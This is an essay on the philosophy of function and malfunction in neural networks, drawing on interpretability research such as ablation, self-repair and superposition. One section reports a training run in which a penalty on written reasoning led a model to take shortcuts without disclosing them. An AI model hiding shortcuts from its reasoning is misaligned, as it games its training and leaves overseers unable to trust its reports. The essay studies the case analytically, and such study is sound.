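In 2024, Garson revised his definition of a population. The members must be of the same type, and they must affect one another's prospects by using common resources, so that one member's use helps or hinders another's. Animals at a water hole qualify, because one animal can drink water that another needs or help another reach the water. Rocks in a tumbler don't qualify, because they only damage one another and don't use common resources.

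The revised definition may still assign functions to some rocks. Suppose a beach has a few sheltered hollows, and round rocks are more likely to roll into them. Each rock in a hollow keeps another rock out and lasts longer because it is there. Roundness then seems to have the function of getting rocks into hollows. Garson could deny that a rock *uses* a hollow, but he would then need a definition of "use" that does not already rely on functions.

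### One network with many parts

An ordinary training run adjusts a single set of weights. Each version replaces the one before, so two versions never coexist and one cannot outlast another. Developers often train several models and release the best one. This is selection in a plain sense, but it selects whole models and does not show which effects of a single neuron made the chosen model better.

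The parts of one network are a better candidate for a population, because they share a limited amount of error to correct. Suppose the toy model has a second weight, v, that multiplies the same input, so that the output is 2 × (w + v). If w starts at 1 and v at 0, gradient descent without weight decay raises both by equal amounts until the output is 6, with w at 2 and v at 1. Without v, w would have grown to 3. It stops at 2 because v has corrected part of the error.

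Larger parts can compete too. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, so it answered all of them correctly but did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. The memorised answers then disappeared from the weights. This is a clear case of differential retention inside a network, because both mechanisms gave correct answers on the training examples but only the general one lasted.

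Whether error counts as a resource is still debatable. Animals need water to survive, but without weight decay a weight would keep its size even if no error remained. Training also usually strengthens or weakens parts rather than keeping or discarding them outright. This is a smaller problem, because Garson accepts Matthewson's argument that his view makes functions a matter of degree. Training can be said to give neurons functions by selection if "resource" is read loosely, but on a strict reading those functions need another source.

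### Functions without a population

Selection may not require rivals. If a prize has only one entrant, who must pass an exam to win it, the exam still selects. Some philosophers therefore treat biological regulation as a form of selection. For example, when blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases insulin, which makes cells take up more sugar. When blood sugar falls, it releases a different hormone. On this view, an activity has a purpose if a regulating mechanism promotes it for its effect, and it fails when it does what the mechanism tends to counteract. The view does not imply that rocks on a beach have purposes, because nothing there monitors and adjusts them.

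A training program fits this description well because it corrects each weight separately, even though the loss measures only the final output. However, a training program is separate from the model and usually stops before release, whereas the pancreas is part of the body it regulates and works throughout the body's life. Regulation may explain what a neuron's purpose was during training, but supporters would have to argue that the neuron keeps it afterwards.

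Millikan's notion of a derived function is another way to assign functions without a population. Roloff explains it in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* with Millikan's example of the chameleon. Suppose the mechanism that colours the skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a pattern that no chameleon has met before, the mechanism's function is to produce that new pattern on the skin. The skin pattern then has the function of hiding the chameleon, although selection never acted on that pattern. A product inherits the functions that its producer performs *by* making it. The producer must have made it in roughly the normal way, but the product may still be malformed.

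Developers reuse training programs that have produced accurate networks. Such a program therefore has the function of producing weights that do well on whatever examples it receives. If the examples are pictures from a warehouse camera, the program's function is to produce weights that find people in a warehouse, and the weights inherit the function of finding them. Conley recommends the same approach for connections between brain cells, which, like weights, do not reproduce.

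The approach works better for a whole network than for its parts. Every neuron in the detector inherits the general function of helping to lower the loss, but this doesn't specify whether it does so by detecting edges, faces or shadows. Its particular job depends on what it contributed to the network at the end of training, and researchers need experiments such as ablation to find that out. Calling this contribution the neuron's derived function adds only the claim that the neuron is for making it.

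The simplest source of a function is someone's intention. The developers wanted the detector to find people, so that has been its function from the start. They seldom have intentions about single neurons, but users can give a neuron a function later. Suppose an engineer finds a neuron that activates whenever a picture contains a ladder, and connects it to an alarm. Detecting ladders is now the neuron's function in the alarm system, and the engineer can decide how reliable it has to be. The neuron may be less reliable than that even if it still does everything it did during training.

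### What each stage of training selects

Language models usually go through several stages of training, each with a different standard of success. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's theory to identify these standards. On this theory, a behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of outcome that made it persist in the past. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things, and the habit persisted because these things were usually flies. A frog that catches a small black flying thing that isn't a fly has therefore failed.

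In pre-training, a model predicts the next word in existing text, and the training program corrects it using the actual next word. Williams argues that this stabilises a tendency to produce *probable* continuations. This stage does nothing to discourage false statements that are common. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, for example by how helpful, honest and harmless they are. Developers train a reward model on these preferences and use its scores to adjust the language model. This stage stabilises *appropriate* answers, including true ones.

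The same answer can therefore succeed by one standard and fail by the other. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model with only pre-training still succeeds if it says "Warsaw", because that is the most probable continuation. But if human feedback has given a model the task of answering truthfully, "Warsaw" is now a failure, even though nothing inside the model has changed.

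These standards also matter for testing parts of a model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that language models name capitals partly by addition. Adding a certain list of numbers to the internal activity for a country made the model more likely to name its capital. The same list worked for many countries but had no effect in 37% of cases. If such a step comes from pre-training alone, Williams's argument implies that its function is to make the output more probable, which usually but not always means more accurate. Chen and colleagues (2023) altered two models' internal records of where cities are and counted how often the models then named the correct country. Williams thinks they should have measured how probable the answers were, because neither model had learned from human feedback.

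The contrast between pre-training and reinforcement learning is less sharp than this suggests. People write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is, so the truth affects pre-training too. In reinforcement learning, the training program responds to the reward model's score, so a false answer that scores well becomes more likely. Williams can reply that the people who compared the answers were responding to their meaning, but most of the people who wrote the pre-training text were also responding to meaning. In both stages, the truth influences training only through an intermediate measure, which can reward falsehoods.

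Between pre-training and reinforcement learning, there is often a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. SFT normally uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, but on text that developers have chosen for its quality. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini, Google's family of models, seem to come from pre-training and SFT together, not from reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise and warns against extending the finding to other model families. The result is a reason not to assume that a behaviour comes from the training stage whose purpose it suits.

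### When selection and intention differ

Developers do not always select what they mean to select. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer shortcuts.

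Whether this silence was a malfunction depends on where functions come from. The penalty favoured reasoning that did not mention shortcuts, and a model can produce such reasoning by taking shortcuts without mentioning them. On Garson's account, functions depend on the history of selection and not on what anybody now wants, even if people's choices shaped that history. If some part of the network kept the shortcuts out of the written reasoning, it was doing what training had selected it to do. But it was not doing what the developers intended, and it made other failures harder to notice.

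On Millikan's theory, whether the silence has a function or is a defect depends on how one describes the function of the training process. If that function is to lower whatever loss the process receives, then the process worked, and the silence inherited a function from it. But if the process includes the people who set it up, and its function is to produce a model that does its tasks honestly, then the silence is a defect in the model.

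Roloff discusses a similar case in the brain. Normally, a rewarding experience releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that led to the rewarding behaviour. Some drugs release dopamine without the reward, so the brain strengthens the connections that lead to taking the drug. Garson and David Papineau say that these connections have the function of making the person seek the drug, and that this function does not derive from the normal working of the learning system. Roloff replies that the function does derive from it, because the brain produced the connections in nearly the normal way. The strengthening process received an abnormal input but is no more broken than a coffee machine with no coffee in it. Likewise, gradient descent worked properly in Google's training run, but the penalty was in the wrong place.

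Garson accepts that different kinds of selection can give a trait conflicting functions. An antibody might have evolved to attack foreign particles, while selection within one person's body has given it the function of attacking healthy tissue. He finds such conflicts interesting and does not think they count against his theory. But anyone measuring malfunction has to say which function they mean. Dragan and Popa's figures describe the behaviour of a whole model, so they do not show that any particular component had the function of hiding shortcuts.

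### Parts with little or no training

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and store a list of numbers called a vector for each one. Developers usually choose the tokens before training and sometimes base the choice on text other than the training data, so a few tokens hardly ever appear in training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. In early 2023, people discovered that some GPT-3 models could not repeat it and produced unrelated words instead. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found such tokens in many models. They checked the vectors for signs that a token had rarely been trained on, such as close similarity to the vectors of tokens known to be unused, and then asked the models to repeat the tokens they had flagged.

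With these tokens, one can in principle count how often training acted on a part. The vector that a model uses to read a token affects the loss only when the token appears. During a long training run, one vector may receive millions of corrections, another three, and another none. If functions come in degrees, as Matthewson suggests, the vector with three corrections has only a very slight function. On Kingsbury's view, any selection is enough, so the same vector has a full function. Both would agree that selection has given no function to the vector with no corrections. The number of corrections helps predict which tokens will cause trouble, whichever view is right.

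The vector with three corrections probably works badly, but it has never worked any better, so it isn't faulty by the standard of its own past. It counts as faulty only because users expect a model to be able to read every token in its vocabulary.

Many models also have a separate vector for *producing* each token, and here even a token that never appears gets a great deal of training. At each step, the model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If a token's probability is p, the slope of the usual loss with respect to its score is

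- p − 1, if the token is the one that came next;
- p, if it is not.

For a token that never appears, the slope is always p, which is positive, so every step pushes the token's score down. Training has therefore done a lot to stop the model from producing the token, without helping the model read it. When a user asks the model to repeat the token and it fails, that failure is partly what training selected.

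Extensive training does not guarantee that a component will work well. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang et al., 2024) studies tokens that contain only part of the code for a character and so depend heavily on their neighbours. Models often made errors when these tokens appeared in unfamiliar pairs. In Meta's Llama 3.1, splitting the same phrases into different tokens reduced these errors by 90%.

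The extreme case is a network that was never trained. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses what the philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an accidental double of a person, implies for AI. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the warehouse detector. The duplicate would find just as many people. On the selected-effects account, however, its parts would have no function, just as the double's heart would have none, but an ordinary copy of the detector's file would inherit all of the detector's functions, even though the two files would be identical.

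Landau and Keren favour Shea's answer that an accidental duplicate lacks settled content at first but can acquire it by learning from feedback. But a network with fixed weights does not learn, so it might never acquire any. The goal-based theory in *Rethinking Biological Functions* does not require a history of selection, but it relies on biological goals, which a detector lacks. It seems simplest to say that the duplicate gets its function from the warehouse that installs it to find people, though it misses the same number of people whichever answer is right.

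A whole network will never arise in this way, but something similar can happen to a small part of one. The weights start out random, so a few neurons may be useful by luck before training begins. On Garson's account, such a neuron could still acquire a function, because training would have changed it if it had been useless.

### Can a frozen component fall short of its own history?

Developers usually freeze a model's weights when they release it. A heart grows anew in each body and may form badly or wear out, but a frozen component stays as it was at the end of training. This causes a problem for any theory that judges a component's performance by the standard of its own past.

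Let X be the level a component reached by the end of training, and d its level now, measured on the same mix of situations. If neither the weights nor the situations have changed, d equals X, apart from chance, so even a poor component meets the standard at release. If the detector found only 60% of people at the end of training and still finds 60%, it is not dysfunctional by this standard. Setting X to the average level over all of training would not help, because most components start badly and improve, so the average is usually lower than the final level.

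The standard could instead be the best level the component ever reached. Later stages of training sometimes damage what earlier stages built, so a component might be worse at release than it was halfway through training. It can then fall short of the standard, but only because its weights have changed since it performed best.

One could also object that the goal of training is a loss of zero, so a component's training history sets a standard higher than any level the component has reached. Goldstein and Levinstein's remark that training creates a clear goal suggests this. If training stops when the toy weight is 1.8, the loss is still well above zero, and on this view the weight ought to be closer to 3. But selection also favours better hearts over worse ones, and nobody infers that every imperfect heart is dysfunctional. The toy weight ought to be 3 only because the developer wanted an output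 of 6, not because of how the weight performed in the past.

A frozen component can therefore be dysfunctional only if somebody alters its weights, its surroundings change, or people judge it by an outside standard. Weights change when users train the model further, round its numbers to save memory, or damage the file. The altered component may then do less than the original, which makes it defective, like a damaged heart.

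A change in the surroundings can cause a contextual dysfunction, as when somebody moves the lamps in the warehouse. New examples may also differ from those used in training. Nanda's network did badly on new examples while it still relied on memory. Othello-GPT was trained without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, but it did equally well on those games. For a single neuron, the surroundings include the rest of the network, so further training of other parts can make an unchanged neuron less useful.

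If neither a component nor its surroundings have changed, people can criticise it only by outside standards. They can compare the detector with what its maker promised, with what the warehouse needs or with other detectors. A component that has always been bad can fail by any of these standards on its first day.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) reach a related conclusion about ordinary programs in *On malfunctioning software*, arguing that software can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction. In their terms, an artefact dysfunctions when it does not or cannot do what it is supposed to do, and misfunctions when it may do its job but also has unwanted side effects. One toaster can be faulty while others of the same model work, but copies of a program all contain the same instructions, so if the instructions are wrong, the fault is in the design and every copy has it.

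This argument applies to exact copies of a frozen network, but learned components differ from ordinary software in two ways. First, programmers can compare a program's instructions with what they meant to write, but nobody meant a particular neuron to have particular weights. Speaking of a design fault in a neuron therefore makes little sense without an outside standard for what it should do. Second, users often compress or retrain their copies of a model, so the copies come to differ, as individual toasters do. A component can then be dysfunctional in one copy but not in the original.

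"Misfunction" describes what happened in Google's training run well. A model that takes silent shortcuts may still score well on its tasks, so the scores alone would not reveal the problem.

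## Finding out what a component does and how well

Training a network doesn't reveal what each part does, so researchers find out by experiment. To study a particular neuron or attention head, they record which inputs activate it. They also remove it, or replace its activity with activity from a different input, and see how the output changes. When several parts seem to work together, researchers call them a circuit and test how much of the network's behaviour the circuit can reproduce.

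Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used all of these methods to explain one small skill of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. When the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary", the indirect object. One way to get the answer is to list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice and give the other.

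Wang's team measured performance as the score the model gives the correct name minus the score it gives the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. However, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model on the same task. Different sentences could explain the gap. A stricter way of scoring could also explain it, because Wang's team compared only the two names, and the model gave the correct one an average probability of just 49%.

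### What activates a component

An attention head divides its attention among earlier words in proportions that add up to 1, and these proportions show where its information comes from. In GPT-2 small, three late heads gave 59% of their attention to the correct name on average. The more attention they gave a name, the more their output raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81.

The team suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they calculated what each head would output if all its attention went to a single name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called the three heads name movers.

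What activates a component can be a poor guide to what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that raises the score of "John" in two unrelated kinds of text, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of what activates this neuron does not mention the name John.

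The answer also depends on which inputs researchers try. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of such research is to anticipate what models will do in unexpected situations, where a description that fits familiar text may not hold.

### Removing a component or swapping its activity

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output with something uninformative and measures how the network's output changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated input.

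Replacing a component's output with zero can do more damage than the loss of its information would, because later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros. They instead used averages over sentences with the same structure and three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name occurs twice. The choice of replacement can even reverse the result. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that when a head in a small model was pushing up the score of the correct next word, setting its output to zero sometimes raised that score further.

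Swapping activity between inputs can show more than ablation, because the researcher decides how the two inputs differ. Some heads in GPT-2 small detect that a name has occurred twice, and four later heads use this information to turn the name movers' attention away from that name. Wang and colleagues tested whether the detecting heads pass on the repeated name or its position. They first measured how far the lead fell when they swapped position information in the four later heads. Swapping in activity that carried a different position in the detecting heads produced at least 88% of that drop, while swapping in activity from sentences with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of it. The detecting heads therefore pass on the name's position, whereas ablation would have shown only that they matter.

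Interventions can also put a network into a state that it would never reach on its own. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that made a language model do four different tasks when he added it to the model's internal activity at four different strengths. Two other vectors each produced their own task, but their sum produced an unrelated one. This makes degrees of function harder to measure, because halving a component's output need not halve its effect and might produce a different effect.

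### How much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces

The final circuit in GPT-2 small contains 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with their averages, the lead fell by 0.46. The circuit therefore kept 87% of the model's performance, a figure researchers call the circuit's faithfulness. But that figure depends on the neurons, all of which the team left in place. When they removed every layer of neurons after the first, the model could not do the task.

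A faithful circuit can be incomplete. If a network contains two identical circuits and either one is enough, a researcher who finds only one has a perfectly faithful circuit but has missed half the mechanism. To test for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared how well each performed. With randomly chosen heads, the two performed about equally well. When the team searched for the combinations that would make them differ most, the difference reached 3.09, almost as large as the original lead. A simpler circuit that left out several types of head was about as faithful as the full one, so high faithfulness doesn't identify a single explanation.

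These figures also apply to only one kind of sentence. Wang and colleagues used their findings to construct harder examples by inserting another sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", in the middle. Both names then occur twice, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

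A network can fail even if each of its parts does what it normally does, and this may be what happens in the harder sentences. The heads that detect repeated names may be detecting them correctly, while the model fails because a repeated name is no longer always the wrong answer.

### Parts that can replace one another

Ablating one component at a time reveals little if another component can do the same job. This is hard to study in a language model, where nobody knows the true answer. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, therefore built an artificial network of 24 parts and gave each part a role in advance:

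- three critical parts, each with a large contribution that no other part makes;
- three redundant pairs, in which either member is enough;
- three complementary pairs, which work only while both members are active;
- two replaceable parts, each with an idle duplicate that can take its place;
- three peripheral parts, which have weak effects;
- two neutral parts, which have none.

Tomaszewski measures the consequence of an intervention I, such as removing a part, by

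C(I) = average of (p₀ − p_I)² ÷ variance of p₀,

where p₀ is the intact network's output for some input and p_I is its output for the same input after the intervention. The average and the variance are taken over many inputs. If the output never changes, C is 0. If the damaged network gives the intact network's average output every time, whatever the input, C is 1.

Removing either member of a redundant pair leaves the other to do their shared job, so p_I is almost the same as p₀ for every input and C is close to 0. If both are removed, the job stops and C might jump to 0.2. Someone who tested each part separately would conclude that neither does anything.

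The remedy is to test pairs and calculate how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones:

J(i, j) = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j).

For the redundant pair, J is 0.2 − 0 − 0 = 0.2. In a complementary pair, removing either member stops the job, so removing the other as well changes nothing. If C is 0.2 for each single removal and for removing both, J is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2.

Twenty-four parts form 276 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Tomaszewski measured the effects of removing 56 pairs in each of 20 versions of the network, then trained a program on the results to predict the effects of other removals. The method is called self-interventional learning because the program's training data come from experiments on the same network it models.

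Even simple ablation ranked the critical parts perfectly. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, the trained program scored 0.54 for redundant pairs, while adding up the effects of single removals scored 0.01. The program failed on complementary pairs, scoring 0.016. Addition was still more accurate over all the test pairs, with an average error of 0.004 compared with the program's 0.027, because most pairs do not interact. This low average hid addition's larger errors on test cases chosen for their interactions, where its error was 0.054 and the program's was 0.028.

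C also shows only that the output changed, not whether it got worse, because it squares the change and does not use the right answers. In GPT-2 small, two heads push the correct name's score down, and removing their direct influence increases its lead. C could rate these heads as highly as the name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that the two heads stop the model from being too confident, which would reduce the loss when it is wrong. If so, the heads may be doing something that training favoured even though they lower the score on this task.

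### Self-repair in language models

Wang and colleagues found redundancy in GPT-2 small when they removed all three name movers at once. The lead fell by only 5%, rather than collapsing as they had expected, because other heads took over. They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Before the removal, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the remaining two favoured the repeated name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines one of the eight, which added 0.07 to the lead in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers were removed.

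Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to do without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport someone plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time. When they replaced the output of a layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often had more influence than before. Layers of neurons that normally lower the score of the most likely answer also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

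Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair, the amount that later parts of the model make up, is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. In some cases the later parts more than made up for the loss, and the model predicted the word better without the head.

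Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Before a language model computes its final scores, it rescales its internal activity to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the activity smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the rescaling multiplies the rest by 1.02 once the head is removed. The new score is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

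Other repair may come from counterweights, which are heads that oppose another head in the intact model and have less to oppose once that head is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that what looks like a response to damage is often opposition that was already there. On the indirect-object task, all seven heads that fit the paper's predicted pattern were counterweights.

Counterweights do not seem to explain all of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads that retrieve information, one by one, from another language model, Pythia-410M. Opposition from other heads fell almost to zero, but backup heads contributed more. A second experiment cut only the direct input from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The opposing heads still responded, but the backup heads hardly did. The two kinds of repair therefore seem to have different causes.

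On the selected-effects account, backing up the name movers is a proper function of the backup heads only if training preserved them because they could replace lost heads. This is possible with dropout, which switches parts of the network off during training. Without dropout, it is puzzling that a network should develop backups for damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, which would make backups useful, but they call this a conjecture. If it is wrong, backing up may be a lucky side effect, as holding up glasses is for noses.

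Self-repair also makes it hard to tell how much a component normally does. The 5% drop means that the model could do nearly as well without the name movers, not that they contributed only 5% of the lead in the intact model. Researchers therefore need to report both a component's direct contribution and the effect of removing it.

### One job or many?

A component's function is harder to identify if it has several unrelated jobs. Many researchers have thought this is normal for neurons. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons puts unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues rated how easily people could interpret the neurons of a small language model, and the median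 neuron scored 0 out of 14.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argued that this view is largely mistaken. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and had helped to find the circuit that made superposition well known. Cammarata counted the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity separately, calling each one a pole. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A neuron could therefore have a different job in each direction and still count as having one job per pole.

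Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures result from growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends on whether one counts weak activity. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting these responses makes its function look broader. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (November 2026), inneratom-ai announced a study to test the figure but had not yet run it.

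*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from another Qwen model. Most of the neurons studied had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Written descriptions of the neurons could be used to distinguish passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. A simulation based on the descriptions also repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablation. These are good results, but a description can pass the first test and still miss a rare second role.

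The same team found that the model needed few of its neurons at once. In the parts they tested, switching off the 92.2% of neurons with the weakest activity for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai compared 23 models at the same rise in loss and found that larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. This complicates the claim that larger networks are easier to understand, but it doesn't show whether each neuron has one function.

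Shone and Dunlap measured what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This fits Cammarata's view but does not confirm the 90% estimate, because a neuron could contribute one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a neuron with only one function may share it with many others.

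The older view may still be right about other parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to be mixed in the running total passed between layers, but not in the MLP neurons.

A component can have several proper functions, just as the white of the eye has two, but its performance is then harder to measure. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that mostly responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. If it stopped responding to tornadoes, its average performance would hardly change, even though it would have lost one of its roles completely.

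The number of jobs a neuron has also depends on how we describe them. Raising the score of "John" is one job, but naming a password program and naming an evangelist could count as two. Fagerberg and Garson would presumably choose the first description, because it is closer to what the neuron does. But training kept the neuron's weights, if it selected them at all, because the answers were right.

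### From causal role to proper function

The experiments described so far reveal a component's causal role. Rabiza (2026) explains the philosophy behind this approach in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. On this view, a part's function is the role it plays in a mechanism, much as in Cummins's definition. A name mover's function is to copy names because that is how it helps produce the answer.

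A component's causal role is evidence of a proper function if training probably preserved the component because of that role. A component that lowers the loss on text like the model's training data is a good candidate for having a proper function, but one that matters only in an unusual test may not be.

In the GPT-2 circuit, for example, two of the heads that detect repeated names are induction heads. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely to come next. But in this circuit, the heads help to pass on the position of a repeated name. Continuing repeated patterns is probably useful in far more of the training text, so it more plausibly explains why the heads exist. Both roles may be part of the explanation, though, and on Kingsbury's view both would then be full functions. Tests on Wang's 15 templates alone would make the less common role look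 like the heads' main job.

Ablating heads on ordinary training text, as Rushing and Nanda did, gives better evidence of what training favoured. This method can still miss a function, because removing a redundant component may hardly affect the loss. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce perfectly redundant parts and think redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers test only one task. A head that seems unnecessary for naming the indirect object may be essential for something else.

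The most direct evidence would come from training. Cammarata's account of how the "iy" neuron grew is a step in this direction, since it describes the neuron's history as well as its present behaviour. To show that detecting "do it yourself" is one of the neuron's proper functions, someone would also have to show that this ability lowered the loss and lasted because it did.

However, it may be unclear what training selected. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with the idea that circuits are units of selection, but came to think that the harder problem is saying what counts as a circuit. In Wang's results, for example, a simpler circuit was about as faithful as the one with 26 heads, so if training selected a circuit, faithfulness does not show which components belong to it.

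Knowing what a component is for does not settle how well it should work, as with hearts. The name movers take 59% of their information from the correct name, but the experiments do not show whether they should take 40% or 90%. Ablation measures how well the model performs without them, which also does not establish how well they should work.

Users can supply a standard, as the engineer did for the neuron that detects ladders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than detectors trained on labelled examples. Such a neuron may be good enough for a user who only needs to improve on a keyword search, but not for one who needs a trained detector's accuracy.

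## A measure of how badly a component malfunctions

A module that answers 71% of its questions correctly may be doing well or badly broken, depending on how well it ought to do and how well the job would get done without it. The malfunction score, M, places a component's performance between these two levels. M is not an established measure in any field. It combines philosophers' accounts of where a standard of performance can come from with scoring methods that reliability engineers and AI researchers already use, and other combinations are possible.

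### The ingredients

Before calculating M, someone has to choose a function and a source for its standard. When training selected one thing and the developers intended another, as in Google's run with the misplaced penalty, M can measure performance against either standard, but only one at a time.

The next step is to list the situations in which the component should perform its function and give each a weight. Reliability engineers call this weighted list an operational profile, and they usually weight each situation by how often it comes up in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies the idea to learned classifiers. It measures unreliability as the probability that the classifier will mislabel the next input, so common inputs count for more than rare ones.

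The component then gets a success grade, s, between 0 and 1 in each situation. A yes-or-no answer gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Partial success is harder to grade. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI systems set up the environments in which software runs. A pilot version graded parts of the work by the share of checks that a system passed. But some tasks had more checks than others, so a single failed check produced five different scores across seven tasks. One failure in four checks gives 0.75 and one in twenty gives 0.95, even if the fault is the same. *FDE-Bench* switched to pass-or-fail grades for whole stages of the work.

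Abstentions need a grade too. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the question to a person. But if every "not sure" earned full marks, a module that never answered would get a perfect score. Giving half a mark for "not sure" on a yes-or-no question avoids this, because a module that always abstained would then score the same as one that guessed.

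The mean performance P is the weighted average of the grades,

P = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. The reference level R is the performance against which we judge the component. The baseline level B is the performance that remains when somebody removes the component or replaces it with something uninformative. The malfunction score is

M = (R − P)/(R − B),

with M = 0 whenever P is at least R. The formula requires R to be higher than B. If a component would add nothing even when it worked as it should, it has no benefit to lose.

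An M of 0.25 means the component has lost a quarter of the benefit it should bring. At 1, the component is no better than having none, and above 1 it is worse than having none, like Barandiaran's mechanism that makes a cold body colder. The scale also works for functions that seldom succeed. For a sperm fertilising an egg, B is zero, so if illness cuts its chance of success to a tenth of normal, M is 0.9.

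### A worked example

Suppose that a module in the warehouse camera decides whether a picture contains a person, and that half of the test pictures do. Its maker promised that it would be right 92% of the time, so R is 0.92. Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time, so B is 0.50. On pictures like those used in training, the module is right 90% of the time:

M = (0.92 − 0.90)/(0.92 − 0.50) = 0.02/0.42 ≈ 0.05.

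Then somebody moves the lamps, and the module is right only 71% of the time:

M = (0.92 − 0.71)/(0.92 − 0.50) = 0.21/0.42 = 0.50.

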